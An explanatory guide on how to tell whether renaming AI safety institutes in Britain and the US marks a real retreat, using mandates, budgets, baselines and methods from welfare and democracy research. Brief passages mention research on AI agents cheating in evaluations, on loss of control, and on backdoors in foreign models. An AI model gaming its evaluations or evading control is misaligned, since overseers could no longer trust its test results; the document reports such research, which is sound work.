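# How to tell a change of wording from a real retreat in AI safety governance

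## What was renamed, and what an observer has to judge

AI safety governance covers the public bodies, laws and company commitments meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Much of it took shape in 2023 and 2024, when several governments founded "AI safety institutes" to test new AI models. In 2025, governments began to drop the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

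By late 2026 the two bodies were in very different positions. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the UK institute was still publishing technical guidance on evaluating models, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described plans to expand its budget. The US centre had changed its name a second time. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both governments had removed the same word, so an observer in 2025 could not have known from the deletion alone which body would keep publishing its work and which would stop.

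### What the testing bodies do, and on what footing

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in ordinary software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each new generation replaces the last at the frontier, so tests that are never updated gradually stop covering the models that matter most.

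A government testing body tests such a model for abilities that might endanger the public, if possible before the developer releases it. Scientists at the US centre examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* They look, for instance, at whether a model could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. The UK institute tests models before and after release, publishes its methods and builds tools for other testers, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

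ABC News uses car safety as a comparison. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes national standards. The US centre does only part of this. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its tasks, which include evaluating models under voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards. None of the listed tasks lets it order a company to hand over a model or hold one back.

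A voluntary agreement is a promise that a company can narrow or drop without breaking the law. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new US centre. President Trump's September 2026 accord with AI companies is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that when officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. A company that misses that deadline faces embarrassment, and perhaps no other consequence.

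A legal duty binds a company even if it would rather not comply. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027, and from then on to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* notes that the EU has both enforceable obligations, under its AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice.

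An observer can more easily detect a weakened statute than a weakened testing agreement, because legislators normally have to amend the statute, which leaves a public record, while the parties to an agreement can narrow it without announcing the change. A tester's access matters as much as its existence. New York has set up its own testing centre, but Engadget points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

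### The changes of name, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founds the AI Safety Institute, which takes over from a taskforce that had started work in April.
- 21 May 2024: The next summit, in Seoul, goes by the name AI Seoul Summit. "Safety" has left the title, but the governments there issue a statement on cooperation in "AI Safety Science".
- 21 November 2024: Testing bodies from several countries and the European Commission form a network in San Francisco. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.
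- February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit. Days later, on 14 February, Britain renames its institute.
- June 2025: The US centre becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- December 2025: The network drops "safety" too, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
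- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, which closes on the 20th.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".
- October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" on the 4th, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. By the 12th the US centre appears in the press as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for example in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
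- 3 December 2026: US officials and the companies in the voluntary accord set their first dates for carrying it out.

The September 2026 order is almost entirely a change of wording. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines the new term, "Super Intelligence", as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and does not require agencies to revise earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Trump's stated objection to the old term was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* tells the executive branch not to acknowledge the old term wherever the order applies. The new term is less clear, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for an AI that outdoes humans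 at every conceivable mental task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* makes the same point and adds that the new label does not address the concerns that made AI unpopular.

The British change of February 2025 is harder to classify, and accounts of it conflict. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* concluded that the institute would also drop "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. The OECD database lists the change as a broadening of the mandate and dates it to January, a month too early.

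Each of these accounts fits only part of the institute. The disagreement is easier to handle if the observer follows each of the institute's functions from one name to the next. Research on crime grew in February 2025, while bias fell outside the stated focus and testing of models before release continued. The renamed network shows similar continuity. Its members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

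### Words and work

Reframing is a change in the names, slogans or stated reasons for a policy that leaves its work, resources and duties in place. Retreat is a fall in what a government or company does, pays for, requires or enforces, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is the date, level or promise the observer has chosen for comparison. Knowing that the wording has changed does not tell an observer whether the work has, or vice versa. The table gives invented examples of the four combinations that come up in practice.

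| Words | Work | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| New | The same | A ministry's AI Safety Unit becomes the AI Resilience Unit, and the same people run the same tests. |
| New | Less | The AI Safety Unit becomes the AI Opportunity Office and closes its biosecurity laboratory. |
| The same | Less | The AI Safety Unit keeps its name and its website, but tests two models a year where it used to test twelve. |
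| Stronger | Nothing new | A minister announces the toughest AI safety regime in the world, and no bill, money or staff follow. |

Only the unit renamed the AI Resilience Unit fits the definition of reframing. The closed laboratory and the drop from twelve tests to two are both retreats, and the drop is harder to notice because no announcement prompts anyone to look. Whether the minister's empty announcement counts as a retreat depends on the baseline. The work has not fallen below last year's level, but it falls short of the promise once the deadline has passed.

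The US centre shows that an institution's name and its work can change at different times. Its current web page at NIST, the standards institute that houses it, is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The task list there is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June 2026. ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports public. So publication seems to have stopped in the summer of 2026, a year after "safety" was removed from the name and some weeks before "Super Intelligence" was added.

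### Two mistakes and who pays for them

An observer can mistake a rename for a retreat, as *Computing* did, at least in part, when it wrote that the UK institute would give up the risks of AI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) still included risks from "the models themselves" among the institute's concerns. A year later, the institute was awarding grants for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry.

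A false alarm of this kind probably harms the body itself first, because people who might work for it or give it access to their models hear that it has abandoned its purpose. It also harms critics if their next warning gets less attention. And a minister who receives the same criticism for changing a name as for closing a laboratory has less reason to keep the laboratory open.

Some criticism of the British rename concerned the direction of the work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. That objection can be right even if the amount of work has grown.

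The opposite mistake is to treat a real retreat as a mere change of name. It mainly harms people who had no part in the judgement. The public may end up using models that nobody outside the company has examined, and legislators may leave a gap in oversight because they believe a testing body fills it. This mistake is also likely to last longer than a false alarm, because a body that is still working can refute a false alarm by publishing something, but outsiders get no such correction when a body has gone quiet.

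The US centre may be testing models and keeping the results inside government, so its silence doesn't prove a retreat either. Its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics fear that this will lead to altered or muted findings, while others argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are possible given what is publicly known, and neither could be inferred from the centre's name.

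An observer who finds a retreat still has to judge whether it was bad. Some governments openly say they have cut earlier rules and defend the cuts as correcting overreach. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new US centre in 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations" had long been passed off as national security, according to the US Department of Commerce. A year later, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credited the growth of American AI to the removal of the previous administration's constraints and referred to "overly burdensome regulation". If an old rule was very burdensome and prevented little harm, scrapping it was both a retreat and good policy. Judging whether that was the case requires evidence of the harm the rule prevented and the burden it imposed, which staff counts and statutes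 don't provide.

For the narrower question of whether anything fell, it makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to obtain and work towards the evidence that is hardest to fake. The observer first fixes a baseline and a unit of comparison, because "less" has no meaning without them, and then reads the names, mandates and summit declarations. Next, the observer checks money and staff, the testing agreements and what they produce, the duties that the law imposes, and the record of enforcement. Companies' own safety policies need the same checks in a slightly different form. The observer has enough indicators to combine into a verdict only after all these checks.

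## Choosing the baseline and the unit of comparison

Two analysts can study the same testing body and reach opposite conclusions if one counts its staff and the other counts the models it tests. An observer therefore has to decide what to measure over time and what baseline to compare it with before collecting evidence.

### Following functions, not organisations

Governments split, merge and rename organisations, so an organisation is a poor unit of comparison over time. If a ministry closes its testing office and moves the testers to a national laboratory, the office's budget falls to zero but the amount of testing can stay the same. An office can also keep its name, staff and budget but do less testing because its managers have moved half the testers to export promotion.

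A better unit of comparison is the function, a task that an observer can track even if it moves to another body or gets a new name. Six functions cover most of what governments do in the name of AI safety.

| Function | What the work consists of | What to compare over time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | People outside the developer examine a model before the public can use it | Share of new frontier models tested, and days of access per model |
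| Research on loss of control | Scientists study how an AI system might escape its operators' direction, and how to prevent that | Researchers, grants and papers on this subject |
| Work on bias and other social harms | Researchers measure, for example, whether a model treats ethnic groups differently | Studies and guidance issued |
| Standards | Experts write down agreed methods, such as how to run and report an evaluation | Standards issued or updated, and how many developers use them |
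| Incident reporting | Developers tell an authority when a system causes serious harm or nearly does | Who has to report, how quickly, and how many reports arrive |
| Enforcement | An authority investigates breaches of the rules and penalises them | Investigations, orders and fines |

Some functions need more than one measure. For example, a body that tests every new model for a single afternoon would score 100% on the share of models tested, even though its tests may not be thorough.

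An observer who records "the UK institute" as a single entry has to give one answer for the mixed changes of February 2025. With an entry for each function, the observer can record those changes separately. The list of functions doesn't include the institute's research on criminal misuse. The observer can add a row for it, but then has to fill in that row for every other body as well, or the list will favour the body that prompted the addition.

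Before recording that a function has ended, the observer should check whether another body may have taken it over. An announcement of the transfer is weak evidence that the function continues, because the new body also needs people who can do the work and, if the function is testing, access to the models.

### Tools from the study of welfare cuts

Political scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s when they tried to work out whether governments had cut back the welfare state. Paul Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996) found little sign of fundamental change in actual policy, even though politicians had talked about cuts for two decades.

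Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) quotes the definition of retrenchment from Pierson's 1994 book. "Programmatic" retrenchment means cuts in social spending and reforms that leave the state doing little to redistribute income. "Systemic" retrenchment means changes in the political environment that make later cuts more likely, and it is easy to miss. If a government keeps its testing budget unchanged but abolishes the testing body's annual report to parliament, it has cut no tests, but a later cut will attract less attention. An observer who follows Pierson therefore looks at budgets and programme rules, and also at whatever protects them.

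Pierson's explanation for the stability he found may not carry over to AI. Pension cuts impose large losses on people who notice and will fight them, while each taxpayer gains little. Developers bear much of the burden of safety testing, while the benefit is spread over a public that rarely knows a test took place, so a testing body probably has fewer defenders than a pension does.

Researchers after Pierson disagreed about how much retrenchment had occurred, partly because they measured different things. Green-Pedersen (2002) named this difficulty in *The Dependent Variable Problem within the Study of Welfare State Retrenchment*. A dependent variable is what a study tries to explain, in this case the amount of retrenchment.

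Researchers usually measured welfare retrenchment by spending. Allan and Scruggs (2004) instead used new data on the welfare programmes of 18 countries, and found considerably more retrenchment than earlier researchers had found using spending figures. Spending can rise even when benefits are cut. If 100 unemployed people receive 100 euros each, the state spends 10,000 euros. If unemployment rises to 150 people and the government cuts the benefit to 80 euros, the state spends 12,000 euros, a fifth more, although each claimant receives less. Similarly, a testing body's budget can grow because computing power has become more expensive, even while the body runs fewer tests.

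More elaborate measures have not removed the problem. *Country-level comparisons of welfare state change measures* (Kühner, 2007) compared several and found that they gave inconsistent, and in several cases contrary, results for individual countries. Kına and Yörük reviewed later studies and found that spending was still the most common indicator, although most scholars had come to prefer measures of what people are entitled to. Green-Pedersen's problem is a reason to check what each author counted before treating two verdicts on the same institute as a disagreement about facts.

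### Density, intensity and ways of dismantling

In *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill describe policy cuts in more detail by distinguishing density from intensity. Density is the number of policies and instruments in a field. Intensity depends on how strict the instruments are, how many people or activities they cover, and how well the state equips itself to apply them.

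Three of the duties that New York's RAISE Act places on large AI developers are registration, safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. If legislators repealed the reporting duty, density (the number of instruments) would fall from three to two. If they extended the deadline to 30 days, density would stay at three but the duty would be less strict. Raising the size at which a developer counts as "large" would reduce the duty's scope, and cutting the staff who read the reports would reduce the resources behind it. Someone who only counts instruments would miss all of these changes except the repeal.

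Bauer and Knill also describe four strategies for dismantling a policy, which differ in whether politicians take an active decision and whether they want the public to notice.

- By default: nobody takes a decision, and the policy weakens through neglect. The observer looks for vacancies that stay open, tests that nobody updates and budgets that inflation erodes.
- By arena shifting: politicians move the policy to another body or level of government, where cuts attract less notice. The observer follows the function to its new home and checks what arrives there.
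- By symbolic action: politicians loudly announce that they are getting rid of a policy, but little or nothing follows. The observer compares the announcement with the rules and budgets a year later.
- Openly: politicians repeal or cut the policy and claim credit for it. The observer reads the amended law.

Symbolic action can lead an observer to record a retreat that never happened. Arena shifting is harder to judge, because governments also move work for ordinary administrative reasons. Only tracking the testing can show whether the US centre's new reporting line to the White House is arena shifting.

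Research on EU environmental policy somewhat supports looking beyond formal decisions. Lenschow et al. (2020) explain why that policy has resisted outright dismantling, and advise scholars to watch implementing measures and enforcement patterns, where subtler shifts show up.

### Drift

Hacker argued that much of the research on welfare cuts had looked for the wrong thing. Scholars searched for laws that reduced benefits and found few, but the risks people faced had grown and the old programmes covered a smaller share of them. He called this drift, which happens when a policy loses effect because its structure stays the same while circumstances change.

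His main example is American health insurance, which most working people get through an employer. Federal regulation of these private plans changed relatively little after the mid-1970s, while medical costs rose much faster than wages and employers remained free to drop coverage. The share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% in 1979 to 54% in 1998. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. No legislature voted for this decline. Opponents of wider public coverage only had to block new laws, as they did in the early 1990s. A researcher looking for enacted cuts would record the failure of that reform as a non-event.

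Hacker describes drift as one of four ways a policy can change. Which is most likely depends on how hard it is to pass a new law and how hard it is to redirect the existing policy from within. Drift is most likely when both are hard. If officials have wide discretion but new laws are hard to pass, they tend to put the old policy to new uses, which is conversion. If politicians can pass new laws but the old policy has strong defenders, they tend to add a competing policy on top of it, which is layering. When both routes are easy, politicians revise or repeal the policy.

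All three of the less open modes are possible in AI governance. Drift would occur if a law covered only models that took more than a fixed amount of computing power to train, and developers then learned to produce the same dangerous abilities with less. Conversion would occur if a testing body's staff gradually moved from examining models for dangers to helping domestic firms sell them. Layering would occur if a government kept a strict reporting duty in force but added an easier voluntary scheme that firms could use instead. To catch drift, an observer has to track the problem as well as the policy, and record failed attempts to update the policy.

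A finding of drift is not evidence of anyone's motives. Hacker warns against assuming that policy should automatically adjust to new risks or that every gap is deliberate. Legislators may have failed to foresee the change, or they may have considered an update and rejected it for good reasons.

### When counts and expert ratings disagree

Observers who agree on the function may still disagree on the evidence. In 2024, for example, scholars argued over whether democracy was declining worldwide. Two well-known indices, from the research project V-Dem and the American organisation Freedom House, showed a modest decline. V-Dem surveys thousands of country experts, while Freedom House's analysts score each country.

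In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng asked whether the decline also appeared in facts that take little judgement to record. Their data, from 1980 to 2021, covered matters such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether opposition parties may compete and whether constitutions limit the leader's power. Ruling parties lost about as often in recent years as around 2000. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders barred by term limits from running again tried to evade the limit in 60 of 234 cases, and the rate showed no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, while the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators, excluding the data on journalists, into an index. In 2020 this index was close to its highest level, although the two expert-based indices had slipped.

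Little and Meng suspected that the experts had become harsher. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. If years of gloomy news made all the experts stricter together, the model would record their harsher ratings as a decline in democracy. Little and Meng claimed only that the evidence for a large global decline was too weak, not that democracy was stable.

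V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues disagreed in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They pointed out that the decline in their data was concentrated in areas that election results capture poorly, such as freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society. They also questioned how objective the countable data were. In one of the election datasets, two coders who recorded the same case agreed on average 83% of the time, and 43% of the entries in the twelve-part index lacked at least a quarter of the indicators. They used the example of counting every country with "democratic" in its name as a democracy, which would include North Korea, to show that a perfectly objective measure can still be useless.

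They also checked whether the experts had grown more pessimistic, which would be expected to lower scores fairly evenly across countries. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined clearly on V-Dem's electoral index, 11 improved clearly and more than 100 showed no significant change. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had revised their earlier scores on any of the variables examined, and those revisions were not systematically more pessimistic.

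In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) have since tested more directly whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered a question on the global trend before they rated the trend in their own country. The others rated their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the experts who were asked about the world first gave their own countries an average of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oddly, the same prompt did make experts significantly gloomier about the quality of restaurants in their country, with an average of 0.63, against 0.71 for the others.

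The result is evidence against a large bias but doesn't rule out a modest one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and changing the order of two questions is a much weaker influence than years of alarming news. In a separate study, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues connected the two kinds of data by using observable facts to predict the expert indices. Their result fell between the two, showing a decline that began later and was smaller than some of the original indices suggested.

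An observer of AI governance will face the same choice between counts and ratings. They can count staff and published evaluations, but they need expert judgement to determine whether an evaluation seriously probed a model for dangerous abilities. According to the guide by Democratic Erosion (2025), a research network, subjective measures have more potential for bias, while objective ones may miss aspects that are hard to measure.

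Counts are also weak measures because the people being measured can adapt to them. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of researchers who detect electoral fraud from suspicious patterns in the digits of reported results. Once officials learn of the method, they can make the digits look random. Similarly, if critics count a testing body's reports, it could publish more of them with less in each.

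One precaution for ratings is to remove names and dates from old and new evaluation reports and shuffle the reports before raters score them. Raters who have read a year of news stories about retreat then can't mark recent reports down just for being recent, unless the text reveals the date. The observer should keep counts and ratings separate for now, because the rule for combining them is part of reaching the final verdict.

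The democracy dispute also shows how much weighting matters. In Little and Meng's index, the recent trend looked worse when countries were weighted by population, but that result depended heavily on India and China. A testing body's record can similarly depend on one or two developers. If it tests nine models from small companies but misses the most widely used model in the country, a count of nine out of ten overstates its coverage.

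### Three baselines for one flat budget

Once the observer has chosen a function and a measure, they can compare the current level with three others: the level at an earlier date, the level the government promised, and the level the problem now requires.

A hypothetical Model Testing Office has a budget of 20 million euros in both 2024 and 2026. Prices do not change, and a thorough test costs 2 million euros, so the office can test ten models a year. Developers release ten frontier models in 2024 and 20 in 2026. In 2024, the minister promises to raise the budget to 30 million euros by 2026.

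| Baseline | Level for comparison | Actual budget, 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier level | 20 million (the 2024 budget) | 20 million | Continuity |
| Promised level | 30 million (the minister's promise) | 20 million | A shortfall of one third |
| Required level | 40 million (20 models at 2 million each) | 20 million | A retreat: the office tested every new model in 2024 and tests half of them now |

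The minister's claim that the government has maintained the budget and a critic's claim that half the new models now go untested can both be true. The minister and the critic will keep misunderstanding each other until somebody asks which baseline each is using.

The earlier level is the easiest baseline to establish from records, but the observer still has to decide whether to adjust for inflation. If prices had risen by 3% a year, the 2026 budget would buy only what 18.9 million bought in 2024, and "continuity" would be a small cut. The comparison also assumes that the earlier level was appropriate, when it may have been extravagant or, in a new body's first year, unusually low.

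Using the promised level as the baseline holds governments to their word, but it favours those that promise little. A government that had promised nothing would have no shortfall to report, even if its budget and tests were the same as those of a government that had missed its target. Vague promises also make a shortfall hard to judge. The companies in the September 2026 accord "will aim to" complete a review by a certain date, so observers could disagree about whether a company that tried and failed had broken its promise.

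The required level is the only one of the three that can be used to detect drift, but it also depends most on the observer's own views. The 40 million figure assumes that every frontier model needs a thorough test. Someone who believes only the five most capable models each year could do serious harm would put the requirement at 10 million and conclude that the office has twice the money it needs. The observer should therefore state the assumption next to the finding, so that readers can argue about their actual disagreement, which is how many models need testing.

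Analysts also have to work out the requirement for both dates. In the example, the office met it fully in 2024 but only half of it in 2026, so coverage fell. If the office had tested only half of the new models in 2024 too, the comparison would show a long-standing shortfall rather than a retreat.

### Fixing the start date first

Suppose a testing office examined four models in 2023, twelve in 2024, and nine in each of 2025 and 2026. By 2026, testing had more than doubled since 2023, fallen by a quarter since 2024, and stayed level since 2025. All three statements are accurate, and an observer who has already seen the numbers can choose among them.

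The length of the comparison matters in real data too. When Knutsen and colleagues compared V-Dem's scores over one-year intervals, they saw hardly any global trend, but over ten-year intervals more countries showed significant decline. Short comparisons can miss gradual change because each year's change is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

Starting from a peak creates a different problem, since every later value will be lower until the series sets a new record. Marquardt and colleagues measured changes in the experts' scores mostly from 2012, when the global average of V-Dem's electoral index peaked. That was reasonable for testing whether pessimism could explain the reported decline, but someone who wanted to know whether there had been a decline at all would need a better-justified start date.

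In AI governance, a start date before November 2023 makes almost everything look like growth, because the testing institutes did not yet exist. Starting from the date of a renaming is also risky, because a government may have made its cuts in the months before, and the reduced level would then become the baseline. The end date matters too, since an observer who compared the US centre's publications in June 2025 with those in spring 2026 would have missed the apparent halt in summer 2025.

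The remedy is to write down the function, the measure, the baselines, both dates and the size of change that will count as a fall before looking at the figures. Marquardt and colleagues did this formally by preregistering most of their analyses, which means putting their plan on record in advance. A dated note to a colleague would give some of the same protection.

Most observers of AI governance follow the news, so they already have some idea of what the figures will show, which can bias their choice of dates. They can reduce this bias by applying one general rule to every body, such as starting from the last full calendar year before the first change of name. That rule gives 2024 for both the UK institute and the US centre. Observers can then repeat the comparison from the year before and the year after, and say so if the conclusion changes. Little and Meng used five-year averages in part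 of their analysis so that a single unusual year would not decide the result, but the UK institute was only 15 months old when it changed its name. For bodies that young, quarterly figures are a better check on whether the starting level was typical.

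## Reading names, mandates and summit declarations

When a government renames a testing body, it usually also publishes a new mandate, the official text that sets out the body's work. The mandate contains far more information than the name. An observer can compare it with the previous mandate line by line, list which functions are meant to continue and which are not, and later check that list against the body's funding, staff and tests.

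### How to mark a mandate

The observer splits both texts into functions and gives each function one of four marks:

- Kept: both texts assign the work to the body, even if in different words.
- Dropped: the earlier text assigns the work, and the later one excludes it or leaves it out.
- Added: only the later text assigns the work.
- Moved: the later text assigns the work to another body or programme.

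An explicit exclusion is stronger evidence than silence that work was dropped, because a two-page letter from a minister leaves out plenty of work that continues. To classify work as "moved", the observer also has to confirm that the programme that took it over had money after the change. If that programme was about to close, the work may have ended.

### The British mandate of February 2025

For the UK institute, the later text is Peter Kyle's letter of 24 February 2025 to the chair of the Commons science committee. A suitable earlier text is the launch announcement of November 2023, in which the government promised that the institute would test new models before and after release and explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI.

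| Function | November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test new frontier models before and after release | Lead in testing models from any country, open or closed | Kept |
| Research on loss of control | Explore even this unlikely but extreme risk | Consider risks "from the models themselves" | Kept |
| Work on bias | Explore bias as a social harm | "Will not focus" on it, because other programmes deal with it | Dropped by the institute, and said to have moved |
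| Work on misinformation | Explore it as a social harm | No mention | Unclear |
| Research on crime | No separate team | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office | Added |

The addition is the most concrete entry, since Kyle had already launched the team and named its partner. He addressed loss of control at the end of the letter, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from AI models as well as from people who misuse them. Kyle wrote that Britain must not ignore these risks, but he didn't assign a team or partner to work on them or give any instructions about them. The letter alone is weak evidence for marking this function "kept", but the institute's later grants for alignment research are much stronger evidence.

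Kyle's written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), is worded differently from the letter. In the letter he wrote that the institute "will not focus" on bias, which sounds like a decision about the future. In the statement he said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The launch announcement fits the letter better, because it had put bias within the institute's scope. Kyle could still be right about what the staff did in practice, which an observer could check by counting the institute's studies of bias before February 2025.

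The government's best-known claim about the renaming is similarly ambiguous. In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Jennings-Trace quoted Kyle, who promised that the institute's work "won't change" and referred in the same sentence to its "renewed focus". She read the new name as a shift towards cybersecurity and away from subjects such as misinformation and the effects of AI on society. The table partly supports both accounts, since most of the security work predated the new name and at least one social harm left the institute's remit.

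Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead feared that a focus on security would lead the institute to examine models superficially and approve them before they were ready, especially for use in defence. She wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships. She did not mention the decision on bias.

Kyle's promise and Khlaaf's criticism therefore address largely different questions, but the government's own announcements gave some grounds for her worry. Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists already worked closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government announced the new name together with a partnership with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models such an institute tests. To tell whether these ties softened any findings, an observer would have to look beyond the mandates and check whether the institute publishes unfavourable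 results about its partners' models.

### Where the work on bias went

Kyle named two places where his department dealt with bias. One was its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy), which he described only in general terms. The other was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for projects that reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems, and it is specific enough to trace.

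The Challenge's timetable was public well before the renaming. Innovate UK told applicants in its *Fairness Innovation Challenge Applicant Briefing* (2023) that their projects had to start by 1 May 2024 and end by 31 March 2025. When Kyle pointed the committee to the Challenge, it had five weeks left. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a summary of the findings published that December, confirms that the Challenge ended in March 2025. A DSIT contract notice (2025) for King's College London's part, worth £37,040, gives the end date as 31 March.

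The renaming didn't end the Challenge, because the government had fixed the end date 16 months earlier. But the Challenge could not have taken over the institute's work on bias, because it opened for applications in October 2023, before the institute existed, and was closing when Kyle wrote. Unless DSIT funded a successor, the right mark for this programme is "ended". The assurance work may have addressed some of the same problems, but an observer would need to find a budget or a team for bias within it to record the function as moved.

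The Challenge was also small, with a little over £465,000 for four projects, most of which concerned particular uses of AI. King's College London worked on a model that predicts which hospital patients are at risk of cardiac arrest, and the Open University worked on one that alerts tutors to struggling students. The Alan Turing Institute examined software that classifies the mood of financial news.

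The fourth project came closest to what a government testing body might do. The company Coefficient Systems tested nine large language models on CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. It asked each model to rank the candidates for four jobs and repeated this 200 times per job. According to DSIT, the models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women as human resources partners and men as senior software engineers. A single project does not replace repeated testing, because the next generation of models may have different biases.

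### Three American mandates

The US centre has had three mandates, counting the task list on its current web page. The first was the strategic vision of May 2024. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) traces the institute to President Biden's October 2023 executive order. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a remit covering the full range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* lists the institute's tasks as testing advanced models, writing guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, and carrying out technical research. The institute was also to support international coordination on AI safety.

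US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement of June 2025 replaced this with six tasks. Testing, guidelines and research stayed, though Lutnick now described the research as collaboration with industry. He dropped individual rights without saying so, and narrowed the risks to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also added a large amount of work on foreign AI, telling the centre to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and track how widely other countries adopt foreign AI.

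The international work is the hardest to classify. In 2024 the institute was preparing a meeting in San Francisco with its counterparts from other countries. In 2025 Lutnick told the centre to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and secure US dominance of international standards. Staff could attend the same meetings under both mandates and argue for opposite things. That fits what Hacker calls conversion, so it would be more accurate to record that the activity continued but its purpose changed than to mark it "kept".

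Loss of control is missing from the 2025 list, which mentions covert behaviour by an AI system only as a danger in adversaries' products, although an American model could behave covertly too. But the words "such as" leave room for other risks, and the centre seems to have worked on at least one. Its current page at NIST carries a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. This subject is closely related to loss of control, because overseers can't rely on test results if an agent cheats. An observer who had concluded from Lutnick's omission that the centre had dropped this function would have to reconsider.

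The stated reasons for the centre changed more than its tasks did. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced the strategy by claiming that "safety fosters innovation". Lutnick presented the same body as a break with restrictive standards and said innovators would "no longer be limited" by them. But the institute's testing had been voluntary, so it is hard to identify a restriction that his statement lifted.

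The third mandate lists the same functions as the second. Apart from the switch from "AI" to "SI", the main difference is that "NIST staff" twice replaces a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which may reflect a reorganisation or just an editor's preference.

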